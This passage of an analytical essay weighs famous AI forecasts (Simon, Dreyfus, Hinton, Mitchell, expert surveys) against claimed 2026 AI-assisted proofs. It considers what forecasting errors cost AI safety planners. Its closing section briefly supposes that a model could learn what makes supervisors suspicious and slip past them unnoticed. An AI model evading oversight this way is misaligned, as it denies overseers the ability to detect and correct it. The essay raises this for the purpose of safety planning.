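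| Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis (OpenAI) | 26 October | None beyond a committee of five physicists | The 1,147-page proof, which OpenAI has not released |
| Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers (Levent Alpöge, with Anthropic's Claude) | 20 November | The organisations behind Lean certified it | An account that people can follow |
| Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force (Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge) | 20 November | None complete | A data file for a key step |

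The Riemann proof has had the strongest check. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it as 17 million lines of Lean code. Within a day the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its mathematics library, certified that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the two groups ran several separately written checkers, two of which are formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled the code independently.

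The certificate does not cover the broader version of the hypothesis that Alpöge says he has also proved. Torres (2026) observes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks do not explain the proof. No one has read the proof in full. The Clay Institute will consider a solution only after it has been in print for two years and won general acceptance, so the institute cannot award the prize before late 2028.

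Simon also said that the computer would "discover" its theorem. Alpöge guided Claude through months of work, although he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". OpenAI's agents worked with less help, but Buckmaster asked whether they had drawn on unpublished drafts that he and Alpöge kept in an OpenAI tool. OpenAI denies that they did. Even with these doubts, it is reasonable to say that Simon's prediction has come true, 29 years late if the Robbins conjecture counts and 59 years late if it doesn't.

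### Dreyfus's forecasts of 1965

Dreyfus gave no dates, but several of his statements about digital computers are definite enough to mark.

| What Dreyfus expected | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers were nowhere near Simon's chess and theorem targets for 1967 | Simon missed both | Right |
| A chess player who could call on a machine to calculate would be a formidable opponent | In 2005 two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters with computers | Right |
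| A program could perhaps beat the average tipster at betting on horses | Bill Benter made a fortune in Hong Kong with a statistical model from the 1980s on | Right |
| Computers would make only slight progress at chess, Go and harder mathematical proofs | Programs beat champions at chess in 1997 and Go in 2016, and produced major proofs in 2026 | Wrong |
| No program could translate everyday language in context or recognise varied patterns | Learned models do both | Wrong |
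| Machines that handle informal situations would have to be non-digital | Learned models run on digital computers | Wrong so far |

In 1965, Dreyfus was right about the programs of his day and the next few years, but wrong about the long run. Simon was mostly right about what machines would eventually do, but he expected it much too soon.

### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that learned models would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

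Ten years later, hospitals still cannot find enough radiologists. American training programmes offered a record number of places in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic employed about 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton has a point about the images. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI support found 29 per cent more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. But radiologists still read every scan in that trial, so it doesn't show how well the software would do alone. Hinton also drew a conclusion about the whole occupation from a forecast about reading images, which is only part of the job. One study of three hospitals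 found that it took 36 per cent of radiologists' time, and the rest went on work such as advising other doctors and supervising scans.

### A method for judging predictions

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, offer a systematic way to do this kind of marking. They count any statement about future AI that evidence could refute as a prediction, and they sort predictions into four types:

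- timelines, which give a date for an achievement;
- scenarios, which say what will follow if something happens;
- plans, which say that a method will work if someone tries it, such as building AI by scanning and simulating a brain;
- claims about the problems with an approach, including impossibility claims.

Predictions about AI can be sorted by how people arrive at them. Some forecasters use a model of causes, extend a trend, or reason from similar cases (the "outside view"). Others rely on philosophical argument, expert judgement or the judgement of non-experts.

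Armstrong and colleagues judge a prediction by first looking for the part that evidence could refute, which is often smaller than it seems. Bruce Edmonds, for example, argued that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. His claim still allows for a program that outperforms people in every situation a person will ever meet.

They then look for unstated assumptions. They point out that Lucas's argument from Gödel treats a real program as if it instantly knew everything that followed from its starting rules, though no program or person does.

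One suggested test of a forecast based on a trend is to imagine that history had gone slightly differently and check whether the trend would survive. The economist Robin Hanson predicted an AI revolution from the spacing of earlier revolutions, such as farming and industry. But the industrial revolution could easily have come centuries earlier or later, so the spacing looks accidental. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, passes this test much better, because it is hard to think of a small change to recent history that would have stopped it.

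When a forecaster's argument has a gap, readers have to rely on the forecaster's judgement. Armstrong and colleagues, like Kahneman and Klein, think experts judge well when problems are predictable and feedback is quick. People who forecast the arrival of human-level AI lack both conditions. Of the 95 dated forecasts from 1950 to 2012 that Armstrong and colleagues used, over a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the forecast, whatever year that was. Excluding dates after 2100, the predicted dates had a standard deviation of 26 years among experts and 27 among non-experts, so the experts agreed with one another about as much as the non-experts did.

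Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish problems that need only hard work from problems that need a new idea. People can estimate fairly well how long the first kind will take. Armstrong and colleagues use the Riemann hypothesis as an example of the second kind, and ask how anyone could predict when mathematicians will solve it.

Armstrong and colleagues found that a good model can be more reliable than the person who made it. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a book with many predictions for 2009, based mainly on the growth of computing power. Nine volunteers judged 172 statements from the book, and 42 per cent of their assessments were "true" or "weakly true", which Armstrong and colleagues call impressive for ten-year forecasts. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned rated 102 of 108 predictions correct, which suggests that he learned little from his misses.

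They describe Dreyfus as an intelligent outsider with no special knowledge of AI whose predictions were "astoundingly prescient". They credit him with being right for the right reasons about ambiguity in language and the cycle of early success and disappointment. They fault him for pushing his claims to extremes, above all his claim that AI was near its limit. They also think that a sensible reader in 1965 had good grounds to reject him. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, had much better credentials, but their prediction of a significant advance in a single summer was much less accurate.

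Saying that Dreyfus was right "for the right reasons" is a little generous, since several of his arguments, such as the one about betting on horses, do not work even against the programs of 1965. However, Armstrong and colleagues also say that most predictions by outsiders fail, and they recommend less certainty in general, not more trust in philosophers.

### Clarke's rule and Mitchell's fallacies

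In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call it impossible. He joked that "elderly" means over thirty in physics and mathematics. One of his examples was Richard Woolley, who dismissed talk of space travel as "utter bilge" when he became Britain's Astronomer Royal in 1956, the year before the first satellite was launched.

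In 2000 the mathematician and Fields Medal winner Alain Connes called the Millennium problems "totally inaccessible to computers", according to The Week's *Proof*. He may have meant the computers of the time, in which case he was right.

Clarke's rule covers only whether something is possible, not when it will happen. Simon was 41 when he made his predictions, which is elderly by Clarke's standard, and he was right that a computer could become chess champion. But it happened in 1997, thirty years later than he predicted.

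In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) writes about people who expect too much of AI too soon. She begins with failed forecasts, such as a 2016 headline prediction of ten million self-driving cars by 2020, and traces this overconfidence to four fallacies.

One mistake is to think that success at a narrow task is a step along a continuous path to general intelligence. Mitchell cites Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* also raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding, and that models could still struggle to plan a wedding.

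Another mistake, which Moravec's paradox describes, is to assume that what people find easy will be easy for machines. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, engineers can probably automate it now or soon. This is in effect a claim about intuition, since a hunch takes about that long. Mitchell thinks Ng greatly underestimated the complexity of unconscious thought. The fire commander could react in a moment only because he had years of experience with fires.

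Mitchell's third fallacy is to describe programs with words for human abilities. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that researchers would name part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understood. He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone. The word "intuition" carries the same risk, because calling AlphaGo's network for proposing moves its "intuition" assumes a likeness to human intuition that needs evidence.

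The last fallacy is to treat intelligence as something that happens only in the brain, when it may depend on having a body.

Mitchell's four fallacies are useful for questioning an optimist, but they are a weak basis for predicting failure. Her abstract lists conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder to build than expected, and ChatGPT appeared the following year. She was right that earlier forecasters had been overconfident, but their overconfidence was little help in predicting what would happen next. Clarke and Mitchell can both be right, because machines may eventually do what some experts call impossible, but decades later than other experts promise.

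### Why famous mistakes are a biased sample

People who urge caution about "never" usually cite predictions that failed. Armstrong and colleagues open a section with a Boeing engineer's remark, about a plane that carried ten people, that nobody would ever build a bigger one. Such remarks are fun to repeat, and hardly anyone repeats the claims of impossibility that held up. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences decided to stop examining supposed perpetual motion machines, along with methods for squaring the circle, doubling the cube and trisecting an angle with ruler and compass. Mathematicians later proved that all three constructions are impossible, and nobody has built a perpetual motion machine.

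A list of failed impossibility claims therefore cannot show how often such claims fail. Measuring that would require collecting the claims before their outcomes were known, as happened with the 95 dated forecasts of timelines. Even then the count would be skewed towards failures, because evidence can refute "never" but cannot confirm it. People also remember optimists' failures, and Simon's four predictions are at least as famous as Dreyfus's.

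Past surprises are also limited evidence that machines will master any given task. Chess, Go and formal proof all have a clear test of success, so the critics' mistake about chess is a weaker guide to tasks without one, such as judging which young scientist to back.

A prediction that something will never be done can be right about one method and wrong about others, as Dreyfus's favourite comparison shows. He likened AI researchers to alchemists, who failed for centuries to turn lead into gold, and added that people eventually managed it, but only by working on the nucleus of the atom. An eighteenth-century chemist would have been right to say that no chemical process would ever do it, but wrong to say that nobody would ever do it by any means.

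An impossibility claim may also rest on an assumption that is widely shared in its field. Computer scientists had long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released what it says is a disproof, and experts have not yet settled whether it is correct. Van Rooij and colleagues' argument against learning human-like thought from data also depends on an unproved assumption about computation, but a weaker one that this disproof would not refute.

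### What groups of experts have forecast

Averaging many forecasts removes some of the quirks of individual forecasters. Respondents to the surveys in the table estimated when there would be a 50% chance of machines with broadly human abilities, and each survey used its own definition of such machines.

| Survey | Who answered | What had to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 AI researchers and theorists | A machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
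| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 AI researchers | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 AI researchers | As in 2016 | About 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | As in 2016 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | A panel of experts, and superforecasters | AI that is better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

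Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The 2026 dates apply only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that such AI exists. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute reports that the median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance.

Small changes in a question's wording greatly change researchers' forecasts about AI. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences, asked some respondents when machines could do every task and others when machines could do every occupation. The dates should be close, since an occupation is a collection of tasks. The median was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, so at least one of these dates cannot reflect a settled view.

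Researchers can already check some of the shorter-range forecasts. In the 2023 survey the typical respondent gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem, within about 27 years, but it took about three. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3 per cent chance and AI experts 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

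That finding concerns benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with marked answers. Mitchell warned that people read too much into benchmarks whose names suggest general abilities, and that models can score well on them through shortcuts. An expert could badly underestimate the scores and still be right about how long it will take software to replace a good lawyer. But an expert who has underestimated scores several times has a reason to predict earlier dates for other abilities too.

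Some forecasters break the question into steps instead. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders considered AI that could do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for no more than 25 dollars an hour. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, given the ones before it:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

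The five lowest numbers are for inventing the algorithms, making them learn faster than people, lowering the running cost, building cheap and capable robots, and expanding chip and power production. The others are for avoiding delays from regulation, AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression.

Multiplying the estimated probabilities of each step lets a critic see which number to dispute, but a modest bias towards caution at every step makes the product much smaller. Ten steps at 90 per cent each give about 35 per cent, while ten at 80 per cent give about 11 per cent. The steps may also depend on one another, since success with algorithms would help engineers to cut costs and design robots. The forecast is about cheap physical labour, so software with excellent judgement in a hospital or a court would not contradict it.

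### What surveys cannot show about intuition

Most of these questions are about performance. A respondent who expects machines to match every profession by 2050 may or may not expect them to have hunches or to reach judgments by the same steps as people. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) deliberately used a definition based on behaviour to avoid arguments about what human-level intelligence is.

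The share of people who answer "never" also depends on the question. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years since Dartmouth, 41 per cent of 123 voters said that machines would never simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. In the 2012–13 survey, only 4 per cent said that the chance of a machine that could do most professions would never reach 50 per cent. The two polls asked different people and set different standards, and the phrase "every other aspect" may have made some voters think of feelings.

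The 2006 voters also answered a question close to the popular argument about understanding the brain. Of 89 people, 21 per cent said that nobody would ever understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, and another 29 per cent thought it would take a hundred years or more. In the 2012–13 survey, none of the leading AI researchers chose whole brain emulation as the research that might contribute most to a machine of human ability, but 46 per cent of those from a conference on general AI did. These answers show what people in each group believed but add no new evidence about brains.

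Such a forecast is itself an intuitive judgement made without useful feedback, and averaging many forecasts does not help much when all the forecasters lack the same information.

### How to word a careful claim

A claim about machine intuition is easier to test if it includes the task, the standard of success, the kind of system, a date, and the reason for believing it. A probability also helps, because a forecaster who says "70 per cent" can learn from a long record of forecasts.

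Take the claim that a computer will never have a nurse's intuition. It could mean almost anything, and on one reading it is already in trouble. In a trial with about 3,000 very small premature babies, published in 2011, fewer babies died when staff could see a computer's score for infection risk based on patterns in the heartbeat. A careful version might read:

*Until at least 2032, no learned model that receives only the written notes will identify infections in premature babies as early as experienced nurses at the cot, with equally few false alarms, because the notes leave out much of what the nurses see.*

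The claim now allows for heart monitors and cameras. Researchers could test the reason behind it by giving the model better notes and seeing whether the gap closes. The claim is also much less impressive than "never", as precise claims usually are.

Hinton's remark is the "soon" claim that most needs the same treatment. In 2016 he could have said:

*By 2026, a learned model will find breast cancer in screening images at least as accurately as a typical radiologist, because clinics have large collections of images with known outcomes.*

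This forecast would have been bold but well founded, and researchers could have checked it without looking at how many radiologists had jobs. It is easier to word the forecast this way in hindsight. The advice to stop training radiologists would have needed a separate claim that software could do every part of a radiologist's work and that hospitals, regulators and insurers would accept it in that role.

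### What mistakes cost people who plan for AI safety

People who plan for AI safety try to prepare tests, rules and emergency measures before a dangerous ability appears. If they wrongly believe that an ability is impossible or far away, they will not have these measures ready. A planner who thinks that machines can't read people may leave out tests for manipulation, or may rely on an experienced supervisor's sense that something is wrong. If a model learns which behaviour makes supervisors suspicious, that safeguard could fail without the supervisors or the model's developers noticing.

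Expecting an ability too early also does harm. Managers may hand a job to software that lacks the judgement for it, as happened with the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian. They may also stop training the people who could have supervised the software, and training a radiologist takes more than a decade from the start of medical school. Repeated false alarms reduce public trust too. Mitchell describes how inflated promises in the 1960s and 1980s led to "AI winters", when funding collapsed, and false alarms could cause funding for safety work to collapse too.

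The two costs are seldom equal, so planners do not need to think an ability likely before they prepare for it. A precaution that works is worth buying if

p × L > C,

where p is the chance that the ability arrives before people would otherwise be ready, L is the loss that the precaution would prevent, and C is its cost. Suppose that p is only 0.4 per cent, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated for their demanding kind of AI. The precaution still pays if the loss is more than 250 times its cost. This reasoning has a weakness, which is that a large enough imagined loss can justify anything. Planners have to compare precautions with one another, and those that are cheap, easy to reverse and useful against several dangers will usually come out ahead.

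Planners also disagree about which achievements should count as warnings. Understanding AI reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic, called the Riemann hypothesis the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". According to the same article, the proof may reveal little about abilities outside mathematics. Tests of other abilities, such as managing a long project with people who disagree, would help show which view is right. It would be best to agree on those tests, and on what to do if a model passes them, before anyone knows the results.
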